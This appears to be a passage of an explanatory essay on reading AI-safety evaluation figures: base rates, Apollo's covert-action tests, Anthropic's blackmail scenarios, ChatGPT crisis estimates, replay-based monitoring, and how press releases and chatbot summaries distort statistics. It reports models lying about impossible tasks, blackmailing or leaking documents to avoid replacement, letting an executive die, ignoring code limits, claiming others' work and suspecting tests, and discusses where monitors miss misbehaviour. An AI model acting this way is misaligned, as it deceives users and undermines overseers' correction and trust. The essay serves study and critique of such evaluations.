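Any misbehaviour rate from a test is conditional on the situation that the testers built. The rate in use is a sum over all the situations that the model meets:

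rate in use = Σ (share of cases in which the situation occurs) × (rate of misbehaviour in that situation)

Suppose a coding assistant receives 100,000 tasks. All the figures below are invented except the 29%.

| Situation | Tasks | Share with a lie | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can do the task | 98,900 | 0.1% | 99 |
| The task is possible but too hard for it | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| The task is impossible | 100 | 29% | 29 |
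| Total | 100,000 | 0.18% | 178 |

The assistant lies on 0.18% of its tasks, and more than half of those lies are about ordinary tasks it could do. The total depends heavily on the invented numbers. If 5% of tasks were impossible, because of missing files or contradictory requirements, the assistant would lie on 1.6% of all tasks.

### One task out of Apollo's set

OpenAI published Apollo's results in the GPT-5.5 system card. Apollo looked for "covert actions", in which a model strategically misrepresents, omits or conceals something its users or developers would consider important. On the impossible task, GPT-5.4 lied in 7% of samples and GPT-5.3 Codex in 10%. On all other covert-action tasks, GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive.

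So "GPT-5.5 lies four times as often as GPT-5.4" is true of only one task. An average over all the tasks would be much lower than 29%, but it still wouldn't be the rate of lying in use, because Apollo did not choose its tasks in proportion to how often users set them. Apollo measured only the second factor in the sum, how often the model lies in a given situation, and only for a handful of situations.

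The card doesn't give the number of samples. If Apollo ran each of the three models equally often, the rounded percentages of 29%, 7% and 10% require at least 41 samples per model. With 41, GPT-5.5 would have lied 12 times and GPT-5.4 three times, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, so the increase on this task is probably real. It also matters more than many laboratory findings, because people do give coding assistants impossible tasks without knowing it.

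### The blackmail experiments

The best-known misbehaviour rates come from situations that are much rarer. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new model shared its values, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

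Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. In the same document, Anthropic calls extreme actions such as blackmail "rare and difficult to elicit". This is consistent with the 84%, because the 84% is a share of the runs within one scenario, while "rare" describes the whole range of situations Anthropic tried.

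The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reported the limited choice and included the word "rare", but its headline mentions only one condition, the threat of removal. Someone who read only the headline could conclude that a chatbot would threaten any user who said they were switching to a competitor.

A month later, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, reproduces its summary chart, in which each rate comes from 100 samples:

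| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The 95% Wilson interval for 96 out of 100 runs is 90% to 98%. That range is narrow, but it applies only to this scenario. A hundred runs of one scenario count as a single observation in an estimate of how a model behaves across different scenarios.

The researchers said that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that they knew of no case of this behaviour in real deployments. They also worried about a "Chekhov's gun" effect, where a model might use the affair simply because the prompt mentions it right next to a threatened shutdown.

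Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, included several of these caveats in Fortune. But the article also says that Claude Opus 4 responded with blackmail "in most of the test scenarios", when the 84% was a share of runs. It calls DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate, although that was the lowest of the five models in the summary chart and not necessarily of all 16. The title of Harvey (2025), *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*, is a larger overstatement. Anthropic had written that models from all *developers* showed malicious behaviour in at least some cases, and it counted leaking documents as well as blackmail.

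A phrase like "all AI models" hides large differences between models in the other scenarios. According to LawAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked confidential documents in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's models did so in 99% or 100%. In the most extreme scenario, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Of the ten models in that chart, DeepSeek-R1 did this in 94% of runs, GPT-4.5 in 7% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. LawAI nevertheless concluded that current models have "virtually no hard red lines" where self-preservation or their goals are concerned. That fairly describes what most of the ten did in this test, but not what Claude Sonnet 3.7 did, although zero out of 100 runs is still compatible with a rate of 3%.

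None of these rates can be converted to a rate in use, because nobody knows how often an AI model with access to a company's email learns both that it is about to be replaced and that the person responsible has a secret. If that happened in one of every ten million sessions, a 96% rate would mean about one blackmail attempt per ten million sessions. Companies that give AI agents more access to their email would make this situation more common, even if the models did not change.

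### Is a constructed scenario evidence of anything?

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and often unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and his colleagues accept that the blackmail study shows that models can produce harmful behaviour. But they argue that it reveals relatively little about how inclined models are to behave this way, or how common such behaviour would be in the real world, because nobody knows whether the models would have done the same in a less contrived story.

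They also object to the lack of control conditions. Many experiments give a model one goal and then hint at a conflicting one, and the researchers call it scheming when the model follows the wrong one. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless version, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if the model wavered between the two, though the experiment has the same structure. This is a good objection to some of the shutdown experiments, but it has less force against the emergency alert test, which had a control. Anthropic left out models that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of runs when the scenario gave them no reason to let the executive die.

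The usual defence is that a constructed test shows what a model can do, not how often it will. Summerfield and colleagues quote a study of insider trading by an AI model, in which the researchers called their result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. One verified case is enough to refute the claim that safety training has made the behaviour impossible. But then the percentage adds little, and a headline citing 96% suggests a frequency that an existence proof doesn't provide.

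Anthropic's later work offers a better defence of the test, that it exposed a fault engineers could repair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour mainly to a gap in the training of the Claude 4 models. Nearly all of their safety training consisted of ordinary chats, without the tools that an agent uses. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma greatly reduced the misbehaviour, even though Claude itself faces no dilemma in them.

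The same study shows why a low rate needs as much caution as a high one. When the researchers trained a model on scenarios resembling the test, its average rate on three such tests fell from 22% to 15%, and it fell to about 3% when they used better-written responses. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour on tests that looked different.

The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on this evaluation and that Anthropic said it had eliminated the behaviour. For Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, the zero is weak evidence because they are the two released models that Anthropic had trained on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. A model that scores zero on the blackmail test may also still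 fail in scenarios that nobody had written yet. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models from across the industry sabotaged code and assisted fraud in new constructed scenarios.

### A small share of 800 million people

Rates from ordinary use often carry the opposite risk, because a tiny percentage can represent a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many of the company's users show signs of a mental-health crisis.

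| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, Zeff (2025) multiplied 0.15% by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million. The same calculation for psychosis or mania gives 560,000, which Zeff reported as hundreds of thousands. The arithmetic is right, and the counts are useful to anyone planning crisis support. OpenAI's post gives only the percentages, which make the problem seem negligible.

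The headline changes the definition. The 0.15% covers users whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and many more people may talk about suicide in other ways, such as asking how to help a friend. The share of messages in the table uses a broader definition that includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, but it is only a third as large because a person who writes one such message among hundreds of others counts fully in the share of users and barely affects the share of messages.

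The three shares can't be added, because some people show more than one sign. Multiplying the weekly count by 52 would count the same people repeatedly. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT causes these crises, because among any 800 million people, some will be in crisis in a given week.

OpenAI called the estimates an initial analysis that could change materially. It defined the signs with the help of clinicians and searched for them in traffic, accepting some false positives in order to miss fewer cases. It did not publish the detector's precision or recall, so the usual correction (observed share × precision / recall) could move the count a long way in either direction:

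| Precision | Recall | People with signs of suicidal planning or intent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | about 670,000 a week |
| 90% | 90% | 1.2 million a week |
| 90% | 50% | about 2.2 million a week |

"More than a million" is therefore a reasonable reading of the estimate, but not a count of people.

### A cut of 65%, from what?

Along with these estimates, OpenAI reported that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less frequent after an update to its GPT-5 model. This is a relative change, and OpenAI did not say how frequent such responses had been before.

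Suppose a billion messages include 100,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, in line with the 0.01% in the table. If ChatGPT used to respond badly to 10% of them, a 65% cut would reduce the bad responses from 10,000 to 3,500. If it used to respond badly to 1%, the same cut would reduce them from 1,000 to 350. The cut prevents ten times as many bad responses in the first case as in the second, but ten times as many also remain.

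For psychosis, mania and similar conditions, the company actually reported three different reductions:

| How OpenAI measured it | Comparison | Undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from recent traffic | August version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer |
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous version of GPT-5 | from 73% to 8%, or 89% fewer |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | 39% fewer |

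The share of acceptable responses in the automated test rose by 65 percentage points, from 27% to 92%, and bad responses in traffic coincidentally fell by 65 percent. A reader could easily confuse the two figures. Like the harassment test for GPT-5.5, the difficult test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) consists of cases chosen because earlier models had done badly on them, so the 27% score does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of real conversations with distressed users before the update.

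Publishing the rates before and after training removes most of the ambiguity. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported that special training had cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. Readers can treat that as a thirtyfold reduction, a 97% reduction or a drop of 12.6 percentage points. Both rates still come from constructed tests, and the relative reduction may not be the same in ordinary use. In the example of the coding assistant, training that stopped every lie about impossible tasks would reduce lying in Apollo's test by 100%, but it would reduce the assistant's total lies from 178 to 149, or by 16%.

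### Testing a different product from the one people use

A test can also use ordinary questions and still differ from ordinary use. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results, which NPR had reported. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

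*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports the companies' replies. Anthropic said that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

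Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because companies increasingly build voting information into the product rather than the model. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now draws on data about registration, deadlines and polling places that an outside organisation compiles with election officials. Software that uses the same model through the developer interface may not have this data.

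But missing safeguards may not be the whole explanation. In Anthropic's own test with over 600 prompts about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. If Claude had searched that often in the nonprofit's test, answers without a search could account for at most 8 percentage points of the roughly 33% error rate. So either Claude searched much less in that test, perhaps because of the interface, or it often gave a wrong answer after searching. Comparable results on the website would point to the second explanation. Anthropic's figures can't settle this, because they measure how often the models searched, not how often they were right.

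The average of 13.9% also has a weighting problem. If the testers asked every chatbot the same number of questions, Claude counts as much as ChatGPT, which has far more users. In that case, the four chatbots other than Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT were wrong about 7% of the time on average. Suppose 70% of voters' questions went to ChatGPT, 5% each to Claude and Copilot, and 20% to the other four. Weighting each chatbot's error rate by its share of questions, as with the situations earlier, means voters would have received wrong or outdated answers about 11% of the time.

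NPR also ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for when pushed. As with blackmail, this shows what the chatbots can be made to do, but it doesn't measure how many voters push them.

### Replaying real conversations

Labs have begun to estimate how often a behavior will occur in use before a model has any users. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.4, with identifying details removed, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each. Software then labelled the new responses. The conversations are broadly representative of real traffic, so common situations count for more than rare ones without anyone having to list the situations or guess how frequent they are.

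This method produced the estimate, mentioned in the discussion of refusals, that 0.056% of turns might violate the harassment policy. OpenAI also used it to look for deception and found some rates higher and others lower than for GPT-5.4. Fabricated facts seemed more common, but the company suspected false positives. Removing names and other details from a conversation can make a true statement look invented, and this may affect the two models differently.

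OpenAI partly checked the method by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and comparing the results with what it had originally done. The two differed, sometimes significantly, so OpenAI warns of bias. In earlier research, however, the company could predict whether a rate would rise very sharply. The method is therefore more useful for predicting large changes than for measuring small rates.

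Replaying a coding session is harder, because an agent runs programs and changes files, and the new model might take different steps from the old one. OpenAI built a simulator that imitates the responses of outside tools and used it to replay sessions by its own staff. A monitor graded the last turn of each replay for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each received a grade of 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither received a 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often overall, almost always at low severity. It sometimes treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question.

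The 0.01% and Apollo's 29% count different behaviours in different situations, so they don't contradict each other and their ratio would be meaningless. The 0.01% is also less exact than it looks, since the card does not give the number of replays. If the figure came from one case in 10,000 replays, the 95% interval would run from about 0.002% to 0.06%. Even an accurate 0.01% would mean 100 serious incidents in a million sessions.

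The estimate depends heavily on how much misbehaviour the monitor misses. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that it had identified as containing grade 3 misbehaviour, and the monitor gave them that grade or higher 97.6% of the time. With only 21 transcripts, however, even a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of 13%. On 63 borderline cases, recall was 69%. When OpenAI removed the description of a type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate an unforeseen type, the monitor gave fewer than half of the serious cases a grade of 3. It gave 95% of them at least a 2, but OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases graded 3 or 4.

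The replays have limits that better monitoring can't remove. Each replay starts from a session begun by an older model or an unfinished version, and OpenAI grades only the last turn, so the method could miss problems that build up over hours of work by the new model. People may also give a more capable model new kinds of tasks. OpenAI treats the result as evidence about use inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety for customers, who work on different things.

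### Models that suspect a test

GPT-5.5's suspicion that it was being tested complicates these estimates, as it did the sandbagging result. In 22.1% of Apollo's samples, GPT-5.5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. If the 22.1% also held for the impossible programming task, and if GPT-5.5 was honest whenever it wrote this, then it lied in about 37% of the remaining samples. It may also have suspected a test in samples where it didn't write so.

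It isn't clear whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested makes the results look better or worse. In Anthropic's blackmail study, as Willison reports, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, which suggests that tests make models look better than they are. But Kutasov and colleagues think Claude took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction. If so, an obviously artificial test makes a model look worse.

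Replays of real sessions should be harder for a model to recognize as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 to distinguish original coding sessions from simulated ones, the model was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.5 may be better at telling them apart.

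## Which ways of stating a number survive retelling?

Before a figure from an AI test reaches the public, company staff usually write an announcement, a reporter shortens it, an editor adds a headline, and a chatbot may summarise the result. Researchers have studied how readers interpret error rates and what happens to claims between a scientific paper and the news, but nearly all their evidence comes from medicine. None of the experiments described here used news about AI tests, so they can suggest how to word such news but cannot show how well the wording would work.

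### What readers make of an error rate

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues gave people at Harvard Medical School a problem. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if you know nothing else about them? The answer is about 2% if the test misses nobody, because among 1,000 people it flags one who is ill and about 50 who are not. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015), a review of such experiments, reports that 18% of respondents got it right and 45% said 95%. Those who said 95% had probably subtracted 5% from 100%, which gives the test's specificity, but the question was about its precision.

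Researchers at Harvard repeated the question in 2014, and 14 of 61 doctors, other hospital staff and students answered correctly (Science News, *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*). That is 23%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 35%, so there is no good evidence of improvement since 1978. The most common answer was still 95%.

The same article describes news reports about a blood test for Alzheimer's disease with "90 percent accuracy". If both recall and specificity are 90% and 1 person in 100 has the disease, 92% of the positive results are false. Among people over 60, where the article puts the base rate at 5%, 68% are false. Science News wrote that the test would be "wrong 92 percent of the time", which is also a mistake. With a base rate of 1%, the test would give the wrong result for 10% of the people tested and 92% of the people it flagged.

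### Counts instead of percentages

*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) argues that judging people's reasoning requires considering the format of the information they receive. It recommends natural frequencies, which are counts of cases drawn from one group.

Suppose 10% of people have an infection, and a test has 60% recall and a 20% false positive rate. To find the precision, a reader has to know the formula and calculate (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2). In natural frequencies, 10 of 100 people are infected, 6 of those 10 test positive, and so do 18 of the other 90. The reader only has to add 6 and 18 to see that 6 of the 24 people who test positive are infected.

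This consistently helps in experiments, but the size of the benefit varies. When Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the Harvard problem with counts, 72% of their participants solved it. Comparing this with the original 18% exaggerates the effect of the counts, because Cosmides and Tooby also stated that the test catches every case, described a random sample of 1,000 people and asked for the answer as "how many out of how many". Hoffrage and Gigerenzer made a fairer comparison in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (1998). They gave 48 German physicians problems about four diagnostic tests, some in percentages and some in natural frequencies. The physicians calculated the precision correctly in 10% of cases with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies.

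The average over many experiments is much lower. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, in which 4% of answers were correct when problems used probabilities and 24% when they used natural frequencies. A press officer could truthfully report this as a sixfold improvement, as a gain of 20 percentage points, or by saying that about three in four readers still get the answer wrong with natural frequencies.

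Weber and his colleagues studied what the other three quarters do wrong. Many participants converted the counts they were given back into probabilities and then could not work through the harder formula. The researchers attribute this to habit, since German schools mostly teach pupils to calculate with probabilities. Reporters may well do the same, converting "99 of 10,098 alarms were right" into a percentage to save space.

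Other psychologists think readers benefit from seeing one group inside another, such as the infected people who test positive within everyone who tests positive, and doubt that the counts themselves help. According to Johnson and Tubau, both camps agree that counts without this nesting are not much better than percentages. An early report on the meta-analysis also fits this explanation. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) covered 30 papers and found that counts had a smaller advantage when both versions of a problem came with a picture.

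The difference matters for AI tests. "The filter flags 99 of every 100 dangerous conversations and 1 of every 100 harmless ones" uses counts, but each count comes from a separate group, so a reader still can't see how often an alarm is right. "In a million conversations, the filter flagged 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones" makes it obvious that only about 1 alarm in 100 is right. Percentages of a common total would in principle work as well, but they are hard to read when events are rare, as in "0.0099% of all conversations are dangerous and flagged, and 0.9999% are harmless and flagged."

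Natural frequencies also work badly when one test follows another, as when a second AI system checks the first one's alarms. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students a problem in which 10 of 1,000 people have a virus. The test finds 8 of the 10 and also flags 95 of the 990 healthy people. With these counts, 36.2% of the students worked out that 8 of the 103 people who test positive are infected. Only 4.9% worked out that about 6 of every 15 people who test positive twice are infected.

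The students also worked on a version with odds and a likelihood ratio of 8. The odds of infection start at 10 to 990, rise to 80 to 990 after one positive test, and reach 640 to 990 after two. Students did worse with this format on the one-test problem (21.6% correct) and better on the two-test problem, though only 10.6% solved it. They also found the format harder to understand.

In all these experiments, people had to calculate a precision that the researchers already knew. A company that has checked its alarms can publish the precision, so readers don't have to calculate it. The experiments don't show whether reporters will repeat the figure correctly.

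### From the press release to the news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) traced claims about health research from the original papers to the news. The study compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 related news stories, with the scientific papers behind them to see whether the releases or stories went beyond the papers in any of three ways.

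| Exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated if the release did | Stories that exaggerated if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim of cause from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study's abstract gives the first figure as 40% of "the press releases", but the figure is 85 of the 213 releases for which the paper, the release or the news contained any advice. The abstract's wording sounds like 40% of all 462 releases, when 85 is 18% of that total.

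The abstract also reports an odds ratio of 56 for animal and cell research, which is easy to misread as "56 times as likely". Odds here are the number of exaggerated stories divided by the number of accurate ones. They were about 6 to 1 after an exaggerated release and about 1 to 9 after an accurate one, a ratio of more than 50. The share of stories that exaggerated was about nine times as high after an exaggerated release as after an accurate one.

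The rates and the number of stories in each group imply that about 70% to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed a release that had already exaggerated. In the rest, reporters added the exaggeration themselves. The error in retellings of OpenAI's 98.7% also came from the retellers, because the system card had described the figure correctly. When the original wording is misleading, even careful reporters will pass the problem on. For example, Anthropic's "true-positive rate" for vulnerabilities is really precision, so a story that copied the term exactly could still mislead readers.

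However, the 2014 study can't establish that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and reporters might independently exaggerate an exciting result, and a scientist who overstates a finding to the press office may do the same in an interview.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested for cause with a randomised trial in nine British press offices. The offices sent the researchers 312 releases shortly before publication. For some releases, chosen at random, the researchers suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence, for instance by writing "may increase cancer risk" where a study had found only a correlation. For others, they suggested adding a sentence explaining whether the study could establish cause. A third group received both suggestions, and a control group received only a trivial change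 of wording. The press offices could refuse the changes.

News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested changes to the claims, and in 52% when they had not. The difference is statistically significant, and the researchers chose at random which releases got the suggestions, so it is evidence that the wording of a release affects the headline. But the whole gain came from releases that received both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched. When the researchers suggested only changes to the claims, 49% matched, slightly below the control group's 52%. The main claims in the text of the stories matched the evidence at similar rates, 62% and 60%.

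The trial had little chance of finding a large effect, because the press offices had already become more careful. Even without any suggestion, 82% of main claims in the final releases matched the evidence, compared with 91% with one. Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the releases by what they actually said, ignoring the random assignment:

| Feature of the news story | If the release had it | If the release did not |
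|---|---|---|
| Headline in line with the evidence | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim in line with the evidence | 67% | 39% |
| Sentence on whether the study can establish cause | 20% | under 1% |

These gaps are much larger, but this comparison has the same weakness as the 2014 study. The last row is still informative, because reporters almost never wrote such a sentence unless the release contained one. Even when it did, four stories in five left the sentence out. A company that explains in a separate paragraph what its percentage covers should probably expect most reporters to drop the explanation. It is harder to drop the denominator from "The monitor blocked 305 of 309 conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe", though neither study tested how often reporters keep denominators.

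In the trial, 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more cautious claims. Press officers may worry that cautious releases get less coverage, and a moderate loss is possible, since the confidence interval runs from a fall to about 46% to a rise to about 61%. Releases with a sentence about cause got more coverage than those without one (66% against 52%), but this comparison ignores the random assignment, so the studies may have differed in other ways.

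The 2014 study also found no clear evidence that exaggeration increased news coverage. Exaggerated releases were covered about 7 percentage points more often in each of the three categories, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a decrease to an increase of 20 points or more.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that press releases overstated causation less often after the 2014 study came out. This doesn't show that the study caused the change, since other things may have happened at the same time.

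### When a chatbot does the retelling

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts or articles, looking for conclusions that had become broader. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people instead of those in the study, used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action.

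In one example, a trial found that a diabetes drug at two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's Llama 3.3 turned this into the claim that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option", omitting the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The summaries contained them more often:

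| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, plain request | With an instruction to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, but they did not test this. Setting the models' randomness to its minimum cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, though most people using a chatbot's website cannot change that setting. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

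The definition of overgeneralisation is strict, and some of the changes it counts seem harmless. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats, and a chatbot wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. This counts as an overgeneralisation because the chatbot changed the past tense to the present. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether claims went beyond the original, but not whether the broader claims were false.

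They then compared machine summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles by experts writing for doctors. They report in the abstract that the machine summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. This phrase comes from an odds ratio of 4.85. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad generalisation, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the machine summaries did, a little more than twice as many. The models did worse than the experts, but a reader of the abstract would probably imagine a larger gap. Experts writing for doctors are also an unusually careful comparison group, and a university's marketing office might have done no better than the chatbots.

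Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025. The rates varied too much between models to apply to the chatbots of late 2026. The kind of error is still worth knowing about because people make it too, as the retellings of the 98.7% show.

### The program that was "91% accurate" about sexual orientation

In 2018 Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang published *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation From Facial Images*, a study of a program they had trained on photographs from a dating site. According to the abstract, the program could distinguish between gay and heterosexual men in 81% of cases from one photograph and in 91% from five. Journalists reported that AI could determine from a man's face whether he was gay.

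The machine-learning consultant Eric Siegel objected to the media's coverage of this test in *The Media's Coverage of AI Is Bogus*, a 2019 article for Scientific American. A "case" in the test was a pair of men, one gay and one heterosexual, and the program was right if it gave the gay man the higher score. Statisticians call the share of pairs ranked correctly the AUC, and guessing would give 50%. Someone looking at a single stranger's photograph has no such pair to compare. Half the men in the pairs were also gay, a base rate far above the share of gay men in the population.

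Wang and Kosinski can answer that they had said so themselves. Their paper warns that 91% does not mean the program is right about 91% of people, and it works through a simulated group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs of each. The results depend on how many of the highest-scoring men the program labels as gay:

| Men labelled gay | Actually gay | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
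| 10 | 9 | 90% | 13% |
| 30 | 23 | 77% | 33% |
| 100 | 47 | 47% | 67% |

To find two thirds of the gay men, the program has to label 100 men as gay and is wrong about 53 of them. It then classifies 92.4% of all 1,000 men correctly, while a program that labeled everyone heterosexual would be right about 93%. Even these figures assume that the program works as well on other photographs as on pictures people chose for a dating site.

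The paper already contained a result in the format that helped the German physicians: of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay. The abstract included the 91% but not the fact that it was a share of pairs.

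## What should labs and evaluators publish with each number?

A lab can prevent misreadings of figures like Wang and Kosinski's 91% by printing the same few facts next to every test result, in the document most people will read.

### A minimum report

| What to publish | Why |
|---|---|
| The counts behind the percentage | Readers can turn counts into a percentage, but not a percentage into counts. |
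| What counts as a positive | Of the 45 reports sent to curl, 91% described a real problem and 11% a vulnerability. |
| Both error rates | A filter that flags everything has perfect recall. |
| How the testers chose the cases | GPT-5.5 broke the harassment rules in 17.8% of responses to difficult cases, but in an estimated 0.056% of ordinary turns. |
| The grader's own error rates | If the behaviour is rare, most of the flags may be the grader's mistakes. |
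| The confidence interval | After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. |
| The number of attempts allowed | A 10% chance of success per attempt becomes 72% over 12 attempts. |
| Precision at two or three plausible base rates, if nobody knows the true one | The same filter can be right in 99% of its alarms or in 1%. |
| One sentence on what the number does not show | Reporters turned the recall of OpenAI's monitor into a refusal rate. |

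For an invented misuse filter, all of this fits into one paragraph:

> Testers wrote 200 conversations that seek weapons advice, with one attempt per request, and randomly sampled 3,000 harmless conversations from last month's traffic. At the threshold used in the product, the filter flagged 188 of the 200 (94%, 95% interval 90% to 97%) and 6 of the 3,000 (0.2%, 95% interval 0.09% to 0.44%). Two chemists labelled every conversation, and a third decided the 31 on which they disagreed. About 83% of flags will be right if 1 conversation in 100 is dangerous, about 32% if 1 in 1,000 is, and about 4% if 1 in 10,000 is. The test did not measure how often the filter stops someone who keeps rewording a request.

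A reader can see from these details that a few wrong labels could change the false positive rate considerably, because the chemists disagreed about 31 conversations and the filter raised only 6 false alarms. The 32% is also rough, since the interval for the false positive rate alone means it could be anywhere from about 18% to 51%.

The definition of a positive should separate serious cases from trivial ones. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy treats all failures alike, whether an AI agent returns results in the wrong format or deletes a company's database. It also reports that mistakes in an answer key can distort some scores more than others. In a test of customer-service agents, the key marked some correct solutions as wrong, which made rightly confident agents look overconfident. On tasks with verified answers,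 nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

For an automated grader, a lab should publish recall and the false positive rate separately, because correcting for the grader's mistakes requires both. Measuring them takes human labels, and a lab can save money by choosing which cases people label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and dividing the rest according to the errors found. The earlier judge of deceptive conversations had 90% recall and 99% specificity, and the true rate of deception was about 0.56%. In that case, their variance formula gives the narrowest interval when about 59 of every 60 labels go to honest conversations, because false positives cause most of the uncertainty.

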